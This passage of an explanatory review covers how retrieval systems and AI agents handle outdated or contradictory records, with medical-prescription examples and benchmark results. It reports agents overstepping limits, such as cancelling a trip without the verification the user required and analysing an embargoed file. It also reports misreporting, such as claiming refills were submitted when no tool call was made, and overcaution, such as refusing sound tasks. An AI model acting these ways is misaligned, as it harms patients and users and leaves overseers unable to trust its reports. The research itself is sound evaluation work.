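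The researchers invented the outdated versions, and many may never have been official advice. The test therefore measures whether a model notices a wrong recommendation, which is not quite the same as recognizing one that is out of date.

The researchers also let models retrieve from a collection that contained only current recommendations. All the models tested this way endorsed more of the current advice, but Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B became worse at rejecting the outdated versions. Among the pairs where Llama-3-8B approved at least one version, the share where it approved both rose from 45% to 70% with retrieval. Retrieving a current guideline on the same subject may have made the outdated advice look familiar. Keeping old documents out of the collection is not always enough, because a user's question can also contain outdated advice. Retrieval worked best when combined with extra training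 that rewarded the models for preferring the current version.

### Results on newer models

Many of the models in these studies date from 2024, but two studies from the second half of 2026 used newer models and still found the problem.

In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules, which the government has amended many times since 1969. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 116 questions, an opening passage stated the wrong version of a rule. No model answered more than 27.6% of these correctly, even with the relevant official documents in the prompt.

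Given the official documents, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 75% of the questions that gave a scenario and a date without a misleading passage, but only 27% of those that also included a misleading passage. Not every failure means that the model followed the passage, because under the strict scoring an answer with the right rule but the wrong date could get no credit.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a different task, in which models checked whether an answer cited a technical standard that had since been replaced. With a correct record of replacements, four models each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. This supports the finding that models use an explicit statement of validity well.

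The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The models also had the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards.

| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
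| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every model did worse with the record than without it. When the entry was changed from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the models still missed the cases the record had caused them to miss. They treated the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that none existed, which is the closed-world assumption from the discussion of empty allergy fields.

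The warning helped three of the four models, but it also led to some errors. Shah and colleagues included 48 older standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. With the faulty record, GPT-5.5 flagged none of them as replaced. With the warning added, it wrongly flagged 8, the same number as when it had only the texts. The model seems to have stopped using the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

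A document's stated expiry date therefore strongly affects the model's answer, which makes a wrong or missing date dangerous. A system can store these dates and track which version replaced which, or rank newer documents higher before the model reads them. The next section covers how well these methods work.

### Whether models should simply trust retrieval less

If one outdated line can overturn a correct answer, it is natural to suggest that models should rely more on what they learned in training. The poisoning data allow a rough test of this. Without retrieval, Llama-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly. With up-to-date documents and the instruction to follow them, it answered all 87. With outdated documents, only 6 of the 64 correct answers survived. If a share *p* of the retrieved documents is outdated, and outdated documents never correct a wrong answer, the expected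 number of right answers is

87(1 − *p*) + 6*p* = 87 − 81*p*.

Llama-70B scores higher by following every document than the 64 it gets by ignoring them all, as long as fewer than about 28% of the documents are outdated.

The margin is much smaller for a model that starts with more correct answers. Suppose GPT-5.5 would also have followed every up-to-date document on all 87 questions. It answered 83 correctly without retrieval, and still got 9 of those right when given outdated documents. Retrieval would then help only if fewer than about 5% of the documents were outdated. The objection is therefore serious for strong models and well-known guidance, and it will become more serious as models improve.

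But a model's memory is least reliable where guidance has changed recently. Ahmed and colleagues compared the 87 medical reversals with 33 older ones that had been settled for years. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered all of the older questions correctly, but only 76% and 87% of the recent ones, respectively. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways. A model can learn of changes made after its training ended only through retrieval. In the customs study, retrieval raised GPT-5.2's average score from 35% to 57%, and supplying the full source documents raised it to 68%.

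Telling a model in general terms to be more skeptical doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) altered the documents for 2,250 questions and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the model to override anything that conflicted with established facts raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%. Most of the gain came from documents with a swapped name or a logical contradiction. For documents with altered times, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 70.0%, which is within the margin of error. Advice that used to be right doesn't look absurd, so a model has less reason to reject it. With no documents, the model scored 44.7%, lower than with the altered ones.

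Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried the opposite remedy. They trained models on text with the names removed, so that the models would learn fewer facts and depend more on the evidence supplied. With imperfect evidence, these models did up to 20–25% better than standard ones in relative terms. However, a model that has learned fewer facts also has less knowledge it can use to detect an outdated document.

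An agent that renews prescriptions can trust retrieval less for only part of its decision. The model may have learned in training that patients who have had angioedema should not take lisinopril, and it could keep to that if an old protocol contradicted it. But it has no memory of this patient to replace the clinic's list, so if it distrusts the list, it has to check another source or ask her.

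## How a retrieval system can tell which stored fact is current

An agent's software can resolve some conflicts between stored entries before the model reads them. Suppose the clinic has corrected the chart of the patient in the lisinopril example. A note from 3 March reads "takes amlodipine 5 mg daily". Her blood pressure stays high, so on 2 June her doctor doubles the dose, and a second note reads "takes amlodipine 10 mg daily". An agent that searches for her amlodipine dose will find both notes.

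The notes differ only in a number that the question "What dose of amlodipine does she take?" does not contain. They therefore get nearly the same similarity score, as the old and new renewal protocols did in the earlier example, and incidental details of wording determine which note ranks first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often retrieval systems return an outdated version of a real fact instead of the current one. It contains 892 facts from the public database Wikidata that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 of them and tested on the other 468. The retrieval system receives the versions of each fact in the order they became true, and then a question about the current value. Plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current one first for 46%.

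When a second note arrives, its similarity to the first may not show whether it repeats the stored fact or changes it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested a rule that treats very similar notes as repeats and less similar ones as changes, using 98 labeled pairs of statements. Contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original statement, and restatements had 0.800. Contradictions can score this high because changing a number alters a sentence less than rewording it does. With only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, the difference is too small to show that contradictions are usually closer, but the two groups overlap almost completely. The best cut-off classed 15 pairs as restatements, but five of those were something else, and it missed 22 of the 32 real restatements.

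### Replacing a fact by its key

Yadav's remedy is a memory system called MemStrata, which compares what statements are about instead of how similar they sound. It works like this:

1. A language model extracts a subject, a relation and a value from each new statement. The March note gives "the patient's amlodipine", "daily dose" and "5 mg".
2. The subject and relation together form a key. The software puts the key into a standard form and looks for a current entry with the same key.
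3. If there is none, the software stores the new fact as current. If there is one with the same value, the new statement is a repeat.
4. If the value differs, the software closes the old entry's validity interval, links it to its replacement and stores the new fact as current.
5. When a question comes in, the software searches only the current entries and gives the model the original sentences.

After 2 June the store looks like this:

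| Entry | Subject | Relation | Value | Valid from | Valid until | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient's amlodipine | Daily dose | 5 mg | 3 March | 2 June | Entry 2 |
| 2 | Patient's amlodipine | Daily dose | 10 mg | 2 June | (open) | (none) |

A search in July returns only 10 mg. Entry 1 stays in the history, so a doctor checking a blood-pressure reading from May can still see what the patient was taking then. Keeping the history also makes mistakes reversible. Murshed found that when the matching was good, closing old entries gave the same accuracy as deleting them, although the store was about twice as large. Letting a model edit the store freely was riskier. In a test on 150 facts, a small model that could delete or rewrite related entries removed some that had nothing to do with the new statement, and for 13% of the facts, no version was left in the search results.

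Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 software facts, such as function names and settings, each of which changed once. A small model answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly with MemStrata and 20% to 43% with ordinary similarity search. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary search and at most 3% with MemStrata. Removing the replacement step cut MemStrata's average accuracy from 99% to 33%.

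Yadav, who develops MemStrata, concludes that ordinary retrieval cannot avoid this error. The tests support a narrower claim, because ordinary search was given no dates, and sorting by date helps a good deal. The test statements also followed fixed templates, from which MemStrata extracted usable keys about 97% of the time. In freer prose, it extracted them only 44% of the time and scored 62%, compared with 74% for ordinary search with a model re-ranking the results. Clinical notes are usually closer to free prose than to templates.

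Databases have used validity intervals for decades, but *MoM* (2026) points out that three of the assumptions behind them fail in an agent's memory. The agent's keys come from ordinary language instead of fixed fields, the model that writes the entries makes mistakes, and the model that reads them has room for only part of the store.

### Doses, dates and names that break the rule

Some facts have several correct values at once. The veteran who went without prednisone was supposed to take 10 mg each morning and 5 mg each evening. If the two doses arrive as separate statements with the key "prednisone, dose", the evening dose replaces the morning one as the current value, and the store shows 5 mg a day instead of 15. Adding the time of day to the key keeps both doses current. But if a doctor later changes the prescription to 15 mg once a day, the new entry has a different key, so all three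 stay current and add up to 30 mg. In a larger StaleBench test that included facts with several values, a method with one slot per fact retrieved 89% of the values that were valid at the same time, while a search that kept everything and favored recent entries retrieved 94%.

Old records can also arrive late. Suppose that on 20 June a clerk scans a hospital letter from April that gives the dose as 5 mg. Yadav's tests used the order of arrival as a stand-in for time, and a system built that way would close the 10 mg entry and make 5 mg current again. The software can prevent this by comparing the dates on which the doses began, but then it depends on those dates being right. Murshed scrambled each kind of information in turn and measured how often the current value came first:

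| Rule for replacing an entry | Dates and order correct | Order of arrival scrambled | Dates scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest arrival wins | 97% | 47% | 97% |
| Latest date wins | 97% | 97% | 49% |

When the old version arrived last for just 10% of the facts, the accuracy of the "latest arrival" rule fell to about 88%. When the rule failed, the search results contained only the outdated value, so an agent could not see that there was a conflict. The "latest date" rule is better for medical records, provided that the date is when the dose began.

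Different names for the same drug cause the opposite problem, in which the software fails to replace an outdated entry. Norvasc is a brand of amlodipine. If a pharmacy reports "Norvasc 10 mg daily" while the chart still lists amlodipine 5 mg, the keys differ and both entries stay marked as current. An agent could conclude that the patient takes two drugs and renew both.

Matching names by spelling doesn't solve this. One of Murshed's methods breaks names into three-letter sequences, then divides the number of sequences two names share by the number found in either name. "Amlodipine" and "Norvasc" share no sequences, so they score 0. "Amlodipine" and "felodipine", which are different drugs, share 6 of 10 sequences and score 0.6. The software needs a drug dictionary that links brands to ingredients. The ingredient alone can be too broad, though, as the varenicline nasal spray showed. With "varenicline,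 dose" as the key, a new prescription for the spray would close the entry for the tablets.

A new fact can also make an old one obsolete without sharing its key. When the cardiologist's letter adds "angioedema from lisinopril" to the allergy list, the key is "lisinopril, reaction". The old prescription has the key "lisinopril, daily dose", so the software leaves it open. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios with implicit conflicts. The models had particular difficulty when one change should have invalidated other facts. Performance improved substantially when the system worked out the consequences of a change as it stored the new information. A clinic could have a rule that flags every current prescription in a drug class when someone records a severe reaction to that class, but somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

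### What imperfect matching costs

To measure the effect of poor matching, Murshed varied how statements referred to people and organizations. The first statement about each fact always used the full name. In the hardest version, later statements used a short form wherever one was available, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table gives the share of questions for which the current value came first.

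| How the software decides that two statements are about the same fact | Full names throughout | Short forms | Points below perfect matching, with short forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% | 65.8 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% | 31.4 |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% | 11.3 |
| Table of alternative names | 97.2% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% | – |

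Exact matching looks almost perfect in the first column only because every statement repeats the same name. A test on records from a single clinic that always writes "amlodipine" would mislead in the same way.

Even perfect matching fell to 82.7%, because the software matched names only when it stored statements. A question about "Marcelo Ebrard" could miss an entry that contained only "Ebrard". Applying the table of names to the question as well raised its score from 77.6% to 91.2%. A renewal agent would likewise need to translate "Norvasc" to amlodipine both when it stores an entry and when it searches.

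Spelling also became less reliable as the list of possible names grew. When the list went from 468 names to 2,995, the spelling method's shortfall rose from 11.3 to 28.6 points. Drug dictionaries contain thousands of names, many of them similar.

Murshed also asked a language model, GLM-4.6, to decide which statements were about the same fact. The current value came first for 85% of the questions with full names and 46% of those with short forms. The failures were mainly due to the model not linking statements that were about the same fact. The model had no list of names, unlike the exact, spelling and table methods, so the comparison doesn't show that models are worse at the task when they have the same information.

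None of these facts concerned medicines, and the table of names was complete because Murshed had generated the short forms from it. A hospital's dictionary may lack a new brand, as happened with Equetro, and the software would again have to rely on exact matching for that brand.

### Correcting a record the model has already processed

Some systems save a model's processed version of a long record so that the model does not have to reread it for every question. This saved version can go out of date because correcting the original record does not change it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) compares rebuilding the saved version with leaving it unchanged and supplying corrections beside it. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

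For the rebuilding test, Shepard trained compressed memories on patient records from the LongHealth benchmark, adding one record at a time. After 13 updates, a memory trained only on each new record answered 37.5% of the questions correctly, barely more than the 35.0% for a memory that was never updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training material raised this to 51.8% and took about half as much computation as retraining from scratch. The test measures how well a memory takes in additional records, but doesn't cover replacing a fact that has changed.

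Shepard separately tested facts that had changed, again on patient records. Each correction repeated the question it answered, then gave the current finding. The corrections raised accuracy on these facts from 10.5% to 65.5%, leaving about a third of the answers wrong.

Further tests on invented texts, using questions that required the model to combine two facts, suggest that naming the question made much of the difference. The model used a single, naturally worded correction about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time when the correction was one of 512 updates. It used a single correction that named the question more than 90% of the time, but it also adopted false values from corrections of that form 88% of the time. "Current amlodipine dose: 10 mg" is therefore probably a better correction than "dose increased at June visit", but the software has to control who can write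 such corrections.

### Four methods and what each one misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first ranking | Correct dates on the entries | An outdated entry that has no newer rival |
| Expiry time | A maximum age for each kind of fact | Any change before the entry expires |
| Explicit validity interval | A recorded end date, or a newer entry that the software matches to the old one | A change that produced neither |
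| Fresh query to the original system | A working connection to the right system | A change that system does not have |

**Newest-first ranking** is the easiest to add to an existing search. The version that Ahmed and colleagues tested takes the four documents most similar to the question and scores each one as

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about replacement.

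Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose a clinic's documents run from 2006 to 2026. Its 2019 renewal protocol has a similarity of 0.90 and a recency of 0.65, which average to 0.775. The 2026 protocol has a similarity of 0.84 and a recency of 1, so it ranks higher with a score of 0.92. But a loosely related 2026 document with a similarity of only 0.60 scores 0.80 and also outranks the 2019 protocol. If the 2019 protocol were still in force, this scoring would wrongly rank it below a less relevant document.

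Ahmed and colleagues tested the formula on medical and legal questions, giving each question one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the formula reduced the rate at which outdated documents led to wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, for Qwen-7B on legal questions. Without dates, the results ranged from a drop of 4.0 points to a rise of about 1 point. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document, which made it worse than no date ranking.

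In StaleBench, sorting the two most similar entries by date put the current value first for 92.5% of the questions. This fell to 53% for facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often not among those two entries. A dose that a doctor adjusts every few weeks would have that many versions. Sorting also leaves the outdated entry in the results, and one of the two models tested answered fewer questions correctly after sorting (33%) than before (56%). Showing the year beside each entry raised that model's accuracy to 96%, with or without sorting. Dates alone helped much less in the earlier test with a single document, where the model had no newer version to compare.

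**Expiry times** let a system flag a fact as possibly outdated even when no newer entry exists. If a medication entry expires after 90 days and the patient stops the drug on day 2, the system treats the entry as current for 88 days after it became wrong. Shorter limits reduce this delay but also expire more facts that are still true. Deleting a record of a penicillin allergy would be dangerous, so the system should recheck expired entries rather than delete them. The right maximum age depends on the fact and the decision it informs.

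**Validity intervals** are more exact, but they help only if the search uses them. Murshed tested Graphiti, an open-source memory system that marks replaced facts as invalid. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current value first only 35% of the time. When facts still marked as valid were ranked above the others, this rose to 83%. A clinic using such a system could see correct end dates in the database and still have an agent that acts on expired entries.

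**A fresh query** to the original system avoids outdated copies and would have exposed the wrong drug numbers in the VA's repository. It takes longer, fails when the system is down, and helps only if the agent queries the right system. On 12 March, the clinic's own chart was the original source for the lisinopril entry, so a fresh query would still have returned lisinopril as active.

### Changes that no source has recorded

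On 12 March, nothing in the clinic's records showed that the patient's tongue had swelled. A program using those records is as likely to renew lisinopril as it would be if the swelling had never happened, however well it ranks and matches the entries.

Querying the hospital would have helped, because the hospital had recorded the reaction. But for the hours between the first swelling and the cardiologist's note, no system had a record of it. Other changes stay out of the record much longer. A patient may stop a tablet because it makes her dizzy, or start taking ibuprofen for her knees, without telling anyone.

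Detecting such a change requires a new observation, such as the patient asking for more tablets earlier than expected. An expiry time can prompt the clinic to ask at regular intervals, but it is set in advance and doesn't indicate whether anything has changed.

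## Whether agents stop when information is missing or contradictory

When the software cannot resolve a problem in the records, such as two amlodipine doses both still marked as current or a blank allergy list, the agent has to notice the problem and stop.

Google's *Sufficient Context* study (2024) looked at a simpler case, models that only answer questions. It sorted retrieved texts by whether they contained enough information to answer. The strongest models of the time did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A person can still check a wrong answer before using it, whereas an agent may act on its mistake before anyone checks, for example by sending a prescription.

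### The same task with and without a defect

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on two versions of every task. In one version, the instructions, data and tools are sound, and the agent should do the work. The other has a single defect, and the agent should refuse or ask the user what to do. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it handles both versions correctly, because a test made up only of defective cases would give full marks to an agent that refuses every request.

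A pair for the lisinopril clinic might look like this. In the sound copy, the chart lists lisinopril and the pharmacy last supplied lisinopril. In the defective copy, the pharmacy last supplied amlodipine, and everything else is the same. An agent that always renews gets the first copy right and the second wrong, and an agent that always refuses does the opposite, so both score zero. Guessing doesn't help much either. If an agent acts with probability *p* whatever the records contain, its chance of getting the pair right is

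*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 25%.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated software environments. Most involve everyday office and consumer tasks, such as documents, flights and retail orders, so the results are only indirect evidence about medicine. In one pair, the user wants a briefing on a legal draft and asks the agent to first confirm that the approved version is from 2024. In the defective copy, the file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025.

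Of the 263 pairs, 131 involve an action that changes something, such as sending an email. For these, a program checks the log of tool calls, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reads the agent's final message. An agent passes the defective copy only if it did not take the action and also told the user about the problem or asked a question. In the other 132 pairs, the user wants only a report, so the result depends on GPT-5.4's reading of the message.

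### Contradictory records are the hardest case

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, statistically tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average score was 45.7%. The models handled about 81% of the sound copies correctly but only 59% of the defective ones.

Scores varied a good deal with the kind of defect. Four of the eight kinds lie in the user's request: ambiguous wording, contradictory instructions, drastic actions and missing details. The table gives the last of these and the four kinds that lie in the tools or the data, since these five are closest to the problems an agent has with records:

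| Defect | Example | Average score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | The user wants a Slack message, but the agent can only send email | 67% | 97% |
| A necessary tool fails | One step returns an error every time | 56% | 76% |
| The data reveal a risk | Files to be cleared carry a "do not delete" label | 55% | 74% |
| A detail is missing | The user asks for "the patient's record" without naming the patient | 51% | 69% |
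| Evidence conflicts | The user gives a meeting time of 2 pm, and the calendar gives 3 pm | 28% | 40% |

Conflicting evidence is the closest match to an outdated record, and agents scored an average of 28% on it, barely higher than they could get by guessing. They usually completed the sound copy of a task and then went ahead with the defective one as well, rather than guessing. A likely reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, whereas two records with different dates both look like ordinary data.

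This category has only 30 pairs, and each model did each task once, so small differences between models mean little. Some pairs may also be flawed. Three outside reviewers judged between 92.5% and 95% of a sample of 40 pairs to be well designed.

A run counted as a failure if the agent withheld the action without giving the user any sign that something was wrong, which happened in about 18% of the runs on defective copies. If these runs counted as successes, the best score would rise to 74.7%. The strict rule seems right for prescriptions, since a patient whose renewal stops without notice may run out of tablets before anyone finds out.

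The newest models tested came out in the first half of 2026. Later models could do better or worse, because the ability to stop has not improved steadily along with other abilities. GPT-5.5 scored higher overall than GPT-5.4 but handled 61% of the defective copies correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did equally well on the sound copies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did about 21 percentage points better on the defective ones.

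### Not looking, not noticing, and noticing but proceeding

An agent can go wrong on a defective record in three ways:

- **Not looking.** The agent never opens the record that would reveal the problem. In the lisinopril case, it doesn't check what the pharmacy last supplied.
- **Not noticing.** It retrieves the pharmacy's list, which shows amlodipine, but doesn't see that this conflicts with the chart.
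- **Noticing but proceeding.** It remarks that the pharmacy supplied amlodipine, then renews lisinopril because the patient asked for her usual tablets.

A required lookup can prevent the first failure but does nothing about the other two. Better conflict detection helps with the second. The third can persist even with perfect detection, so preventing it may require a block in the prescribing software.

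Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how common these failures are. In 97 of their pairs, the defect becomes visible only while the agent is working. For each of the 1,637 runs on the defective copies, they found the first tool result that showed the defect. They used a language model to do this when the defect was in the data.

| What happened | Share of all runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
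| The agent stopped correctly | 62.6% | – |
| The defect was in a result the agent had received, and it proceeded | 27.6% | 74% |
| The defect never came up in the run | 8.6% | 23% |
| The agent acted before the defect was visible | 1.2% | 3% |

The paper concludes that agents fail mostly because they don't comply with a warning, rather than because they are unaware of it. The 74% figure doesn't establish this. It shows that the agent had received the information, so the cause wasn't a failure to look, but it doesn't separate cases where the agent missed the problem from cases where it noticed the problem and proceeded anyway.

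In one task, the user wanted to know where two peaks in heart rate had occurred, and the location log placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. Gemini 3 Flash ran a checking tool that compared only the times of the entries, then reported that they were fully aligned. It seems not to have accounted for the distance. Other models suggested that the user was probably in transit. The researchers count this as explaining away an impossibility, because nobody walks that fast. But 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car, so the explanation isn't absurd unless the user was known to be on foot.

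In other runs, the agent had clearly noticed the restriction. GPT-5.4 opened a file marked confidential and embargoed, mentioned this, and analyzed the contents anyway. In another task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveler, and the researchers made that tool fail. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and then refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times, got an error each time, and cancelled the trip. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It looked at the user's account record, decided that was enough verification, and cancelled.

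Opus's shortcut may be the hardest of these to guard against, because it is a reasonable way to confirm someone's identity. But the user had asked for a particular check, and the agent substituted its own. A renewal agent that cannot reach the laboratory could similarly accept a kidney result quoted in an old letter.

How often agents failed to look depended on the model. The share of runs in which the agent never came across the defect was at most about 3% for the GPT-5 family, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 8% to 20% for the others. It was about 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score. The test environments were fairly simple, typically with about a dozen tools, and most tasks needed only one environment. An agent in a hospital has many more places to look, and it may not have access to some of them, such as the cardiologist's letter.

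Agents can also see a conflict where there is none. In one record, the status field still read "disputed", but two other fields showed that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models treated the dispute as resolved and finished the task. The other two, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped because of the outdated status. Medical charts contain many such outdated entries, and an agent that stopped at each one would hand over cases it could have settled.

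### Acting first and objecting afterwards

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those on defective copies, the agent carried out the action and then told the user that it had held back or could not proceed. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention, and it was concentrated in a few models. When the defective copy involved an action, GPT-5.1 did this about 10% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 9%.

The paper describes a related failure in which the agent discovers the problem too late. A user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a flight. The contradiction was in the original request, so the models could have found it before acting.

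A renewal agent that failed in this way might send the lisinopril order to the pharmacy and then write to the patient that it needs to check her allergies first. Staff who read only the message would think no order existed. They would have to check the log of tool calls to find the order, as the benchmark does for tasks that involve an action. In the report tasks, where only the final message counted, 17 of the 115 runs passed.

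A safe outcome can be misleading, because something other than the agent may have prevented the harm. When one user asked to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account, three models attempted it, and the transfer failed only because the account held $4,825.33. Similarly, if a hospital judged a prescribing agent by how many harmful prescriptions reached patients, the agent could look safe because the pharmacy's software had blocked its harmful orders.

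The agents were about equally careful whether or not a task required them to change something. They refused or asked in 63% of the defective tasks that involved an action and in 62% of those that called only for a report.

### What an instruction to be careful achieves

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to check before it acts. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to verify that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. They reran the whole benchmark with three models.

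| Model | Sound copies handled correctly | Defective copies handled correctly | Both copies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 85% | 44% → 75% | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 88% | 43% → 67% | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 56% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 51% |

The two models that had acted too readily improved a lot. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the instruction made it worse overall, because it refused or asked on 41% of the sound tasks, up from 19%.

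An agent can catch more defects just by refusing more often. To separate this from a real improvement in judgment, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of defective copies on which the agent holds back, *F* is the share of sound copies on which it does so, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. An agent that refuses more often without telling the copies apart any better raises both terms, and *d*′ stays about the same. That is what happened to Opus 4.7, which went from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 1.49 to 1.90 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1.32 to 1.80, so those two did become better at recognizing defects.

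These gains may be larger than an ordinary developer would get, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing which defects the benchmark contained. A milder instruction that a developer might write without that knowledge raised Gemini 3 Flash to 56% and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 48%.

### Choosing between deciding, asking and deferring

AgentAbstain accepts either a refusal or a question, so it doesn't test whether an agent chooses the more suitable one. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models that choice in medical diagnosis. They showed the models 50 synthetic patients at four stages each, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded findings visible, for a total of 200 evidence states. At each stage a model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more finding or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not reveal how much was still hidden.

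At least two of the three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. They disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients even when all the findings were visible. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a patient gets an answer, a question or a place in a doctor's queue. Some of the differences may come from settings, because the researchers turned off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults.

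Qwen requested more information in 80% of the cases at the first stage and in 50% after it had received all the available evidence. With the full evidence, Gemini did so in 6% of cases and GPT in 2%. Qwen's requests weren't necessarily mistakes, because it had no way to detect that no more evidence was available, and a doctor could still have examined the patient or ordered a test. But they do show that an agent needs a way to handle questions that nobody can answer.

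Asking is useful only if the agent picks a good question. When Qwen asked, it saw a list of the hidden findings, without the answers, and chose one. Yang and Wu compared the results with those for a finding picked at random from the same list:

| After one more finding (105 cases) | Chosen by Qwen | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen then gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
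| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The difference in correct diagnoses is 5.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.9 to 14.3), which could easily be chance. The evidence that chosen findings made Qwen more willing to diagnose is borderline, since one statistical method narrowly supports it and another narrowly fails to. In 24 of the 105 cases, the random pick was the finding Qwen had chosen. In the other 81, the chosen finding led to a better outcome than the random one 16 times, a worse one 16 times, and an equally good one 49 times. Yang and Wu drew only one random finding per case, and more draws might give a clearer answer.

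If the pattern is real, it is worrying when agents act on records, because an extra fact could make an agent more likely to proceed without making it right more often. The patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets could truthfully answer that she takes one every morning, but the agent would still have the wrong drug.

The option to ask also had mixed effects on Qwen's decisions as a whole. When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the options to ask and defer, it correctly diagnosed or referred 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong, but no longer gave a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 it had got right. It also diagnosed some cases on which it had abstained, some correctly and others wrongly. Overall, correct diagnoses fell by 13.5 percentage points, while wrong ones changed by only about one point. With full evidence, however, wrong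 diagnoses fell by 14 points. The study can't show which referrals were justified, because the dataset gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right time to ask or defer.

### Agents that act for simulated patients

A renewal agent has to talk to the patient as well as read the record. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on this at Amazon, using the same 1,200 scenarios for each. A language model plays the patient, and the agent has the patient's record and 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, with 3 as the pass mark. These two models also took the top two places, so it would have been better to use two other models as judges.

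Clinicians who rated a sample of the conversations were within one point of the judges 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the area. The judges were nearly a point stricter than the clinicians on clinical safety, so the judges don't seem to have been lenient in general, though they could still have favored conversations that resembled their own.

The areas most relevant to records are clinical safety, accuracy in carrying out tasks, and triage, which means working out how urgent the patient's problem is:

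| Model | Passed on safety | Passed on task accuracy | Passed on triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 58% | 32% |

Triage was the weakest of the three for every model in the table. Agents reliably recognized obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with several illnesses and many medicines asked for something routine, such as a refill, because they often processed the request without asking any clinical questions. They therefore missed information that the patient knew but the database didn't contain. The lisinopril patient was in the same situation, since a message about running low on tablets gave no hint of an emergency.

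Asking for missing information is harder when patients volunteer little. All the agents had lower triage scores when the researchers made patients terse, stoic or skeptical. GPT-5.5's average score varied by 0.79 points between personality types, the most of any model.

Some failures occurred after the agent had the right information. Several Claude-based agents told patients that an appointment was on July 2, although the booking tool had returned July 3. The weakest models had a more serious problem, the reverse of post-hoc abstention. Qwen3-Next-80B often told patients that it had submitted a refill or booked a visit when it had made no tool call.

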